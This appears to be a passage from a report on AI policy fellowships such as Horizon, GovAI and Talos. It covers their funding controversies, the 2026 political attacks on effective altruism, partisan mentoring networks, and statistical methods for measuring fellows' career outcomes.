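The yearly figures are hard to reconcile. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives total revenue of $4.35 million for 2023, but Grantable records the $11.8 million from Good Ventures in the same year. Horizon may have counted a multi-year grant as income when the funder first promised it. Until someone compares the original filings, the figures are more reliable evidence of who supports Horizon than of how fast it grew.

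Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* also lists grants from Horizon of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. These grants don't give Horizon control of the other programs, but a newcomer who wants advice from outside Horizon's circle may want to know that some of the alternatives have received Horizon money.

### Politico and the Washington Examiner

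In October 2023, Politico described more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was then leading an inquiry into how to regulate AI, and each of his three main partners, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

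The critics in Politico's reporting feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would immediately restrict technology companies. Lazzaro added that the fellowships showed how Silicon Valley was trying to influence officials from inside the government.

The Washington Examiner raised almost the opposite worry two years later. It focused on export controls, which took effect immediately and cost a large technology company some of its sales. Both Horizon fellows whose profiles mentioned such controls received offers to stay in government, which the newspaper presented as a way for Horizon's influence to outlast its fellowships.

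The newspaper also reported that Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programs had both worked at a Georgetown University think tank founded by RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who later sat for a time on Horizon's advisory board. Newcomers can get introductions faster in a circle this small, but several mentors from it may give the same advice because they learned it in the same place.

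The funders of programs other than Horizon have also attracted attention. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* relays a separate Politico report that technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, supported AAAS while its fellows advised Congress on AI. A program that replaced philanthropic money with company money would therefore still face suspicion about its funders' interests. More recently, Crozier's (2026) *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* extended the Examiner's inquiries to organizations that warn the public about AI.

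Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* is much more favorable. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, interviewed several current and former fellows and other people in policy, and all of them praised Horizon's ability to find good placements. It also pointed to Horizon's bipartisan advisory board. The interviews are weak evidence on whether funders' views affect what fellows do, because they concerned whether Horizon deserved more money, and fellows who owe their jobs to a program are likely to speak well of it.

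### The charge of a conflict of interest

Tim Stretton of POGO told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and that this was a conflict of interest. In his view, fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

"Industry" is a loose description of Horizon's funders, most of which are charities, but there is some connection. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Funders can also care about a policy, such as the export controls that the Examiner looked at, for reasons other than profit. A foundation that believes AI could cause a catastrophe has an interest in AI law even if it would earn nothing from it.

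If applied strictly, Stretton's test would rule out most expert fellowships, because funders seldom pay to place experts on subjects they don't care about. The Senate's ethics rules contain a similar restriction, which the Senate seems to apply narrowly. One reply to Stretton is that a senator who hears only from company lobbyists is no better protected from outside interests. As with pairing schemes, disclosure and an independent check of the fellow's advice would be more practical than excluding fellows.

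Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions, that it does not screen applicants for ideology, and that hosts direct the work. But fellows still suggest ideas. A legislative director who asks an AI expert for options, for example, may choose among three that the expert thought of.

A funder also would not need to give instructions if most fellows already agreed with it. A program can get such a group without screening anyone, by advertising where like-minded people will see it. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on an EA website, categorized the program under "global catastrophic risks". Horizon also recruits through university careers pages, which reach a much wider audience, and the share of its fellows who come from each source is not public.

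Some evidence suggests that fellows disagree with one another. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows hold a wide range of views on EA and export controls. Some fellows have also published essays that criticize apocalyptic arguments about AI or oppose heavy regulation. The essays are better evidence than the anonymous remark because anyone can read them, but they don't show how common such views are.

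Horizon could settle much of this by anonymously surveying applicants and fellows about their party and their ties to EA. If it published the totals at application, offer and placement, readers could see whether the group became more uniform at any stage. With only 35 fellows in a cohort, it would have to combine several years so that nobody could identify the people in small categories.

### Influence on particular bills

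The Washington Examiner's main legislative example was the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the bill in August 2025. It would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final act that December.

Banks's office did not reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The public evidence shows only that the office had a fellow and then introduced a bill that many of Horizon's supporters would like. The fellow may have written the whole bill, checked a few technical terms, or worked on something else.

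The order of events could also mislead, because a senator who already wants to restrict chip sales to China has a good reason to ask for a fellow who understands chips. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also wrote letters about Nvidia's dealings with China with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Examiner itself noted that national security hawks also support export controls. Banks might well have introduced the bill without Horizon's help.

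Politico's findings are even harder to test. In describing them, Lazzaro names offices, funders and subjects, but no provision that a fellow wrote. Rounds and Heinrich are also on the list of AAAS hosts, so fellows with different sponsors may have advised their offices, which would make it harder still to attribute the result to one funder.

None of this shows that fellows lack influence. Wagstaff's list of ideas for Senator Mark Kelly led to a bill on consumer education about AI. The randomized trial of researchers' meetings with congressional offices found that outside experts could change the language of legislation, and a fellow who works full-time in an office has many more chances to do this than a researcher who visits once.

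To attribute a particular bill to a fellow, an investigator would need dated drafts that show who added which text, and a record of what the office had planned before the fellow arrived. Neither is easy to get from a congressional office. A program could estimate fellows' influence in general by comparing offices that received a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but did not get one. If demand for fellows exceeded supply, the program could choose the host offices by lottery.

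### The attacks on effective altruism in September 2026

The Trump administration began attacking EA by name in mid-September 2026. Several heads of AI companies had just called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies. On 14 September, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Under Secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, placed groups linked to EA in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organized effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

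The administration's stated reason was that AI safety rules would cause the United States to fall behind China. Forlini also mentions worries that slower AI development could hurt the stock market. She suggests that opponents of regulation were using EA to discredit a much broader fear of AI. If so, they had limited success at first, since a Politico poll found that 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

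A week later, a memo by a Trump political adviser was circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo accused EA of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of caring more about shrimp than families. The memo's main target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says he is not a member of the movement. The published extracts concern Anthropic and EA's beliefs and name no training program, though the word "pipeline" could easily apply to fellowships.

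Criticism also came from the left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced EA because it justified their wealth and power. A Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that EA's beliefs were crazy and dangerous, though the donor had invested in an AI company and so had a stake in the argument. A fellow with ties to EA may therefore still face suspicion after moving to a Democratic office.

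EA's defenders mostly responded by citing its charitable record. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), an article in the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter, Singer cited $1.4 billion that donors had sent to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, which expects the money to save more than 340,000 lives. That answers the charge that EA neglects living people, but it doesn't help a host office decide whether a fellow will give impartial advice on AI.

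### Effects on fellows and hosts

There appears to be no public report of an office rejecting a fellow, or of a fellow losing a place, because of these attacks. It may be too early for such reports. Applications for Horizon's 2027 cohort closed about two weeks before the attacks began, and the fellows will not look for hosts until April and May 2027. GovAI was still inviting people to apply for future fellowships in October 2026, but that does not show how many people applied or which officials would meet them.

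Before the attacks, conservative institutions had few obvious objections to people from Horizon's programs. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026), a copy of a Horizon announcement from May, attendees of the previous year's workshop were working at or affiliated with the White House science office, the House committee on competition with China and the American Enterprise Institute. If such people start leaving these places or stop mentioning Horizon in their biographies, that would be an early sign of harm.

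Fewer placements in federal agencies would be a less reliable sign, because changes unrelated to EA have also closed routes into government. Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows program, which had brought people with advanced degrees into the civil service since 1978, and agencies dismissed hundreds of its fellows or put them on leave, as Fortune (2025) reported. To separate the two causes, someone could compare how the same agencies treat fellows whose sponsors have links to EA and those whose sponsors do not.

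A dispute over another program suggests how politicians might respond. In July 2026, a House committee moved to reform the Truman Scholarship after reports that it favored Democrats (Rodriguez, 2026, *Truman Scholarship, a Democrat 'Talent Pipeline,' on Path to Reform*). The federal government funds that scholarship, so Congress can change its terms directly. Horizon depends on private money, so its opponents would have to persuade offices not to host its fellows, or tighten the ethics rules for all outside sponsors, including sponsors they support.

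Mentors can prepare fellows for questions about funding without asking about their beliefs. Fellows should be able to explain in two or three sentences who pays their salary, what the funder hopes for, and who assigns their work. Concealing a connection to EA would be risky, because an office that learned about it from a newspaper would have reason to doubt the fellow's other statements.

### Programs for one side

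Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that there was "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right". Congressional staff kept telling him that their boss wanted to do something about AI but had given no further direction.

The foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship is meant for such people in mid-career staff jobs. The foundation also co-sponsors the AI Policy Leadership Network, which is for more senior policymakers. A conservative staffer may be more willing to ask a basic question there than at an event run by people the White House has just attacked. But the network's trips to San Francisco let AI companies present their case, so members also need other sources.

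On the Democratic side, alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations launched the American Innovation Policy Forum in July 2026. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* describes a plan to define a Democratic position on AI before the 2028 election. The forum planned to hold listening sessions around the country and base recommendations on them, and its fellows would brief lawmakers on these recommendations from the fall. Former senior officials from regulatory agencies and the White House would advise the fellows.

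This arrangement would give fellows regular advice from people who have run federal agencies, which few research fellowships offer. It would also teach them the policies and habits of two particular administrations. A former Biden official may be able to explain very well why a rule took three years to write, but may be less reliable on whether the rule was a good idea.

Neither side has published an evaluation comparing what and how much its fellows learn with the results of a mixed program. Reporters' questions about Horizon's funding also apply to these programs, because a sponsor that openly belongs to one party can still have donors with a commercial interest in AI.

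### Access, jobs and errors

Political variety among mentors affects which jobs a newcomer can find through them. A mentor who spent fifteen years in Democratic offices may know hardly anyone who hires for Republicans. Affiliations can also matter in the executive branch. When people at Anthropic asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it, and one later told Axios that Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. The administration and its allies also thought the company employed too many Democrats and liberals from the Biden years.

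Elections change how useful each mentor's contacts are. Democrats will hire most House committee staff from January 2027, while Trump's appointees continue to run the agencies. A fellow who wants to work on a House committee and later at the Department of Commerce would need introductions from both parties. A program that chose all its mentors for their contacts in one year's government would soon need different mentors.

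Like-minded mentors can also miss the same mistake. Suppose three people read a fellow's memo and each has a 50 percent chance of noticing a serious flaw. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent. If they think alike and overlook the same things, that chance stays at 50 percent no matter how many of them the fellow asks.

Alex Roark, who founded the Democratic forum, gave Axios an example of what a group of technical experts might overlook. A vast data center was announced in Utah in the same month that the governor asked residents to save water during a heat wave, and the developers' plans were later rolled back. A mentor who thinks mainly about dangerous AI capabilities or about competition with China could judge such a project without considering the residents. But a group that starts from local complaints may overlook a security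 problem that no resident has noticed.

Party is only a rough measure of these differences. Two Republicans may disagree about AI if one fears China and the other fears regulation, and a Democrat from a technology company may share the second Republican's view. Party matters more for introductions and jobs than for catching errors, and a program that wants to catch errors would do better to look for mentors who disagree about the policy in question.

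### Mixed or separate networks

The best argument for separate networks is that they reach people who would avoid a mixed one. A young conservative may not apply to a program that the administration associates with its enemies, and may never learn how AI systems work if that is the only program available. Members who share basic aims can also discuss how to achieve them without repeatedly arguing about the aims themselves. When their party wins power, it has staff who understand the subject.

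The case against this is that important bills often need support from both parties. The Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages on the most advanced models, came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Banks and Warren worked together on chip exports. A fellow who has heard only caricatures of the other party's concerns will be bad at judging which compromise that party might accept.

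Separate programs might also make AI safety a partisan cause. Forlini reports fears that the attacks on EA could destroy the emerging common ground on AI rules. If one party's program teaches fellows that AI risk is a hoax and the other's teaches them that every objection is company-funded, each side will give less weight to the other's good arguments.

But a politically mixed cohort can still have one-sided discussions. If 70 percent of a cohort leans left, as in the EA survey, and the program forms discussion groups at random, about 34 percent of groups of three and 17 percent of groups of five would consist entirely of people who lean left. The few conservatives in the cohort might also keep quiet if they expected everyone else to disagree, particularly in front of possible employers.

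A reasonable compromise is to separate career advice from criticism of the work. A fellow could have a career mentor from the party they hope to work for and regularly show drafts to someone from the other party. This would take the second reader perhaps an hour a month. It would suit placed fellows less well, because they may not be allowed to show an office's drafts to outsiders, but they could practice on published bills.

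The fellow writing the memo on AI incidents could send the same two pages to a former Republican aide and a former Democratic aide. If both object to the definition of a near miss, the definition probably needs revising. If only the Republican objects to the cost for small companies, the fellow has learned which votes the bill could lose but still has to decide whether the objection is right.

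## Career outcomes of former fellows

Most fellowships judge their success by where their fellows work afterward. They publish high placement rates, but they count different outcomes, and none of the rates shows how many fellows would have found the same kind of job without the program.

### Placement, retention and self-reported impact

Horizon reports that "nearly 100%" of selected fellows find a host, according to Binghamton University's copy of the July 2026 announcement. A high rate is unsurprising because Horizon pays the salary, so hosts risk little by accepting a fellow. Horizon also reports that over 90 percent of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs after the fellowship.

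The second rate used to be higher. When Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, Founders Pledge reported that everyone who had finished was still in policy or public service, though it thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a repost of the call for the previous cohort, also gave 100 percent but included alumni who had gone on to graduate school. *Senior Program Associate*, a Horizon job advertisement, gave only "a large majority". The rate may have fallen because some alumni left policy as the group grew, or because Horizon stopped counting graduate students. The announcements don't give the number of alumni or how long after the fellowship Horizon checked.

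According to *Support Talos AI policy placements*, a fundraising appeal by Talos Network, 58 of the European fellowship's 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70 percent) moved into roles "directly contributing" to advanced AI policy and safety. This measure is narrower than Horizon's, which counts any policy or government job. Talos presumably wouldn't count an alumnus who went to work on farm policy, so its lower rate doesn't mean it is less effective than Horizon.

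In GovAI's most recent alumni survey, former fellows reported that the fellowship had increased the impact they will have on AI governance by around 40 percent on average. To answer, they had to predict the results of a career that has barely started and estimate what they would have achieved without the fellowship. The average also doesn't show how the benefit is spread. Every fellow may have gained 40 percent, or one in five may have tripled their impact while the rest gained nothing.

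Surveys taken after short events are even weaker evidence about careers. Nearly 90 percent of people who attended a Horizon workshop on AI policy were more excited about a policy career afterward, according to the La Follette School, but that excitement may fade during a long job search.

### Fellows who take another fellowship

The largest public dataset on alumni comes from outside the programs, in Chris Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go*, which draws on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programs. The post probably dates from late 2025 or early 2026. Another writer has dated it to January 2024, but it counts 62 people from Talos Network, which takes 40 to 50 people a year and had graduated only 66 when it was raising money for 2025. Talos is therefore unlikely to have had 62 alumni a year earlier.

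| Program | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Before this one | After this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 118 | 24 (20%) | 15 | 12 |
| ERA | 84 | 25 (30%) | 8 | 17 |
| Pivotal | 67 | 17 (25%) | 8 | 10 |
| Talos | 62 | 20 (32%) | 11 | 12 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33%) | 4 | 0 |
| MATS | 218 | 45 (21%) | 33 | 15 |
| All nine programs | 647 | 139 (21%) | 80 | 72 |

Three of the nine programs are for technical researchers and journalists. At least 13 people appear in both of the last two columns, so they have done three or more fellowships. Among the governance programs, direct moves were most common between GovAI and ERA, with 13 people making one.

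Clay thought it inefficient that 11 percent of fellows went on to another fellowship. The true share is probably higher, because the data include people still in their first program and fellows often leave less prestigious programs off their profiles. But a second fellowship isn't necessarily a failure. One person may need six months of funding and advice to change careers and another only three, and a fellow who moves from ERA to GovAI gets a second supervisor. It would be more worrying if fellows took another stipend because they could not find a job, but their profiles don't reveal why they took it.

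Clay also estimated that about 80 percent of alumni were still working in AI safety, and that about 4.5 percent worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Both figures are rough because Clay used AI tools to extract the data and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. The LinkedIn data also leave out people who no longer mention the fellowship. Clay found 218 MATS alumni, while MATS reports having 446. If those who left the field are more likely to have dropped MATS from their profiles, the 80 percent estimate is too high.

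### An audit of 17 programs

In 2026, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs audited how 17 of them measure their own results. The specialist used AI to search for published figures, then checked each one against the program's live web page.

None of the 17 programs had published outcomes for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants, matched outsiders or a randomized control group. None had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate of the survey they relied on, two stated their method's weaknesses next to the headline figure, and one gave a full cost per successful outcome. Funders had put at least $70 million into such programs. The best-funded ones generally shared the fewest details, while AI Safety Camp, which has run on as little as $60,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside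 assessment and publish it in full.

Only two of the audited programs, Horizon and Talos, exist mainly to train people for policy. MATS, ERA and SPAR take some policy or governance fellows, and most of the others train technical researchers or teach AI safety more generally. The audit did not cover GovAI, IAPS or TechCongress, so it is not evidence that they also lack comparison groups. GovAI lists evaluating the program's impact among its research managers' duties.

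MATS was one of the more open programs. In its alumni survey, which 46 percent answered, 78 percent of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. The auditor objected to combining the two answers because "possibly" is a weak claim. The auditor was more struck that 30 percent of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated may well have entered the field anyway, so the survey could reflect how well MATS selects people rather than how much it changes them.

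A MATS staff member replied that the program aims to get talented people into AI safety jobs faster, even if many would have got there eventually. In the same survey, 10 percent of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 percent said by one to six months. The auditor answered that aiming for speed makes the program easier to evaluate, since anyone can compare how many months admitted and rejected applicants took to find a first job.

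The MATS employee also suggested that AI Safety Camp had been open because it had struggled to raise money and needed the assessment more than richer programs did. The employee said that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has done several detailed internal studies of MATS. It has not published them, so applicants and smaller donors can't use them.

ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, responded by publishing an assessment it had previously used only to apply for funding. The assessment included the response rate and the cost per outcome. ML4Good said it would try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

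### Two counterfactual questions

A former fellow's job counts toward a program's counterfactual impact only to the extent that things would have gone differently without the program. That depends on whether the fellow would have entered the field anyway and whether someone equally good would have filled the job otherwise.

In a hypothetical program, 90 of 100 fellows enter AI policy. If 60 of them would have done so anyway, the program brought 30 people into the field. If employers would have found equally good candidates for 20 of those 30 jobs, only 10 jobs are better filled because of the program. The 20 displaced candidates may do other useful work, which would add to the benefit, but the 90 percent placement rate does not measure any of this.

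The cost of each success to a funder depends on how many fellows succeed and how many of those would have found similar work anyway. Talos Network expected to spend €2.5 million in 2026 and trains about 50 fellows a year. If 70 percent of them succeed, each success costs about €71,000. If half of the successful fellows would have found similar work anyway, the cost per additional success doubles to about €143,000. These estimates are crude because the budget also pays for a new program for senior professionals.

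Asking fellows about their alternatives addresses only the first question. To address the second, a program has to ask employers. A commenter on the Talos appeal asked whether its fellows reduce AI risks more than "the counterfactual hire" would. Soon after an employer makes an offer, a program could ask it who else was in the final group and what it would have done if the fellow had not applied. 80,000 Hours has come closest to this, by reporting 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organization to hire someone it was not otherwise considering.

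The second question is partly easier to answer for a fellow placed in Congress. The office usually has no budget for the post, so without the program it would probably have no AI specialist. But an office that wanted one might have taken a fellow from AAAS instead.

Placement programs may also help employers without bringing anyone new into the field. A congressional office with two hours for hiring can choose among people Horizon has already tested. Horizon could estimate the time saved by asking offices how long a similar search would have taken.

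### Fellows and finalists in older programs

The closest thing to a proper test covers public service fellowships unrelated to AI. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) compared fellows with finalists who were not offered a place or not matched with one. The study followed 2,141 people from four American programs, including the Presidential Management Fellows program, which President Trump has since ended.

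Linos and her co-authors used difference in differences, which compares how much each group changed. If the share of fellows in government jobs rose from 20 percent before the program to 70 percent afterward, and the share of finalists rose from 25 to 45 percent, the estimated effect would be 30 percentage points, the fellows' gain of 50 minus the finalists' gain of 20. The method allows for differences between the groups at the start, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the program.

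The study's estimate was also 30 percentage points in the year after the fellowship. The gap later narrowed but was still statistically significant eight years after the program began. Fellows were no more likely than finalists to have a job, but finalists more often worked in universities, consulting, law or other private business.

This result is encouraging for placement programs, though 57 percent of the finalists also worked in government at some point. An evaluation that tracked only the fellows would have credited the program with many people who would have entered government anyway. The estimate may also be somewhat too high, because selectors presumably rejected some finalists for good reasons.

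Linos and colleagues could not identify why fellows stayed. One possible reason is that some agencies can hire fellows directly at the end of the program, without a slow application process. Good supervision may also help, but the study has no data on it.

The study did not include AAAS, which runs the best-known American science policy fellowships. AAAS has placed fellows since 1973, so it could compare careers over decades, whereas Horizon's first fellows started in 2022. It would be a better match for AI fellowships than the four programs in the study because its fellows are also technical specialists, many of whom could return to well-paid work outside government. But AAAS has no single list of finalists, because its partner societies choose many of the fellows.

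Former fellows of older government technology programs are hard to track. FEDmanager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* describes research that relied on LinkedIn, public résumés and former fellows' own reports, because the government does not track their careers. A surprising number could not be traced online within a year. The research also suggested that some fellows leave because they start looking for a permanent job too late, and that they should begin six to eight months ahead. On that schedule, a junior Horizon fellow with a six-month term would have to start looking by the first day of the fellowship.

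### Near misses and regression discontinuity

AI fellowships could use their rejected applicants as a comparison group, most simply by comparing the last people admitted with the first people turned down. Selection is imprecise, so these groups should be similar in ability and motivation. A researcher could look up both groups 18 months later and count how many people in each work in AI policy. Most of the information is public, and the program would not have to change how it selects fellows. It would need applicants' consent, or another lawful basis, to use their scores for research.

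Regression discontinuity is a more careful version. Suppose a program scores applicants from 0 to 100 and admits everyone who gets at least 80. The researcher plots the share who later work in AI policy against the score, and fits one line to the applicants below 80 and another to the rest. Stronger applicants do better with or without the program, so both lines will probably slope upward. If the program makes a difference, there will be a jump at 80, and the size of the jump is the estimated effect. If 10 percent of admitted applicants decline their places, the researcher divides the jump by 0.9 to estimate the effect on those who took part.

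The method works only if the score decides who gets in. At GovAI, staff make recommendations in a decision meeting, and at MATS each mentor ranks applicants separately. If a meeting moves an applicant from 78 to 81 because the interview impressed someone, applicants on either side of the cutoff are no longer comparable.

Critics of the proposal pointed out that it measures the effect only on borderline applicants. A member of ML4Good's team thought the best three participants in a course often achieve more than the other twelve combined, and no rejected applicants are comparable to them. The auditor replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither had data on this. A study of borderline applicants would still help a program decide whether to expand from 60 places to 70.

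Another difficulty, judging by Clay's data, is that applicants who narrowly miss a place at GovAI may go to ERA and get a supervisor there. Comparing them with GovAI fellows would then show how much better GovAI is than the next fellowship, and the difference could be small even if both are very useful.

A lottery would give clearer results. A program could admit its strongest applicants as usual and draw lots among the next 40 for the last 20 places. The MATS employee objected that mentors there are hard-to-replace volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that picking slightly worse fellows could waste the mentors' time. This objection is weaker if the lottery includes only applicants the mentors consider equal.

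### How many fellows a study needs

Small cohorts are the main practical problem. Researchers commonly want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none. To compare two groups in which shares p₁ and p₂ succeed, with average p̄, each group needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)² people.

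If 80 percent of fellows and 50 percent of near-miss applicants end up in AI policy, a study needs about 39 people per group to detect the difference. If 70 percent of near-miss applicants do, the difference is a third as large and the study needs about 293 people per group.

Horizon's largest cohort had 35 fellows, slightly too few to detect even the large effect. Detecting the small effect would take 293 fellows, or more than eight cohorts of that size, and by then the program and the job market would both have changed. GovAI, with around 100 places a year, could reach that number in about three years.

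Regression discontinuity needs more people because it has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of a high score. If scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is at the average, it needs about 2.75 times as many, or roughly 800 per group for the smaller effect. Several programs would have to combine their data, and the average effect might hide large differences between them.

A small study can still be worth doing if it reports a range of plausible effects. But if a comparison of 35 fellows with 35 applicants who were narrowly rejected finds no significant difference, a funder shouldn't conclude that the fellowship failed.

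### Measuring the mentoring itself

Job placement would be a poor test of mentoring even if it were measured perfectly. A fellowship also provides money, introductions and a line on a résumé, any of which can lead to a job. A well-connected mentor who never reads a draft may place more fellows than a careful one who has no contacts in Washington. Hiring freezes lower every mentor's placement rate. A mentor who helps a fellow realize that policy work doesn't suit them has done something useful, but the outcome counts as a failure in the placement rate.

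Alumni say that fellowships helped them in several ways. In a 2025 MATS survey with 123 respondents, 32 named greater research or technical skill, the most common single benefit. A stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference together received 75 mentions. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond. Most respondents were also technical researchers, so the balance of benefits may be different for policy fellows.

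A direct test would be to grade fellows' work. Each fellow would write a two-page memo on a policy problem in the first week and another on a different problem in the last week. Half the fellows would get the problems in reverse order, in case one is easier. Everyone would have the same documents, time and AI tools, because differences in software could affect the grades. Former officials would grade whether a decision maker could use each memo, and researchers would grade whether its claims hold up. Neither group would know who wrote a memo or when.

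Fellows might improve just because they had written such a memo before. To separate out the effect of mentoring, the program could randomly assign half the cohort to get a mentor's comments on a practice memo every week and the other half once a month. Both groups would have the same stipend, seminars and line on their résumés, so a difference in their final memos would probably come from the comments. The second group could have its extra sessions after the test so nobody loses out.

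Comparing memo grades takes fewer people than a study of careers. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in grades takes about 63 fellows per group. If first and last grades correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first grade cuts that to about 32, which GovAI could reach with two London cohorts. A program would have results within a year.

Memos don't test everything a mentor teaches. Programs could also score fellows' predictions about bills, or give fellows a draft law with known flaws and count how many they find. Judging when to approach a senator is harder to test, but programs could turn the exercise with documents from a past case into a test. Former staffers would grade whom each fellow chose to approach and when, without knowing whether the fellow had a mentor.

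Programs could start with records they already have. If a mentor noted on a fellow's first memo that an agency lacked the power to enforce a proposal, the program could check whether the fellow repeated the mistake in the third memo.
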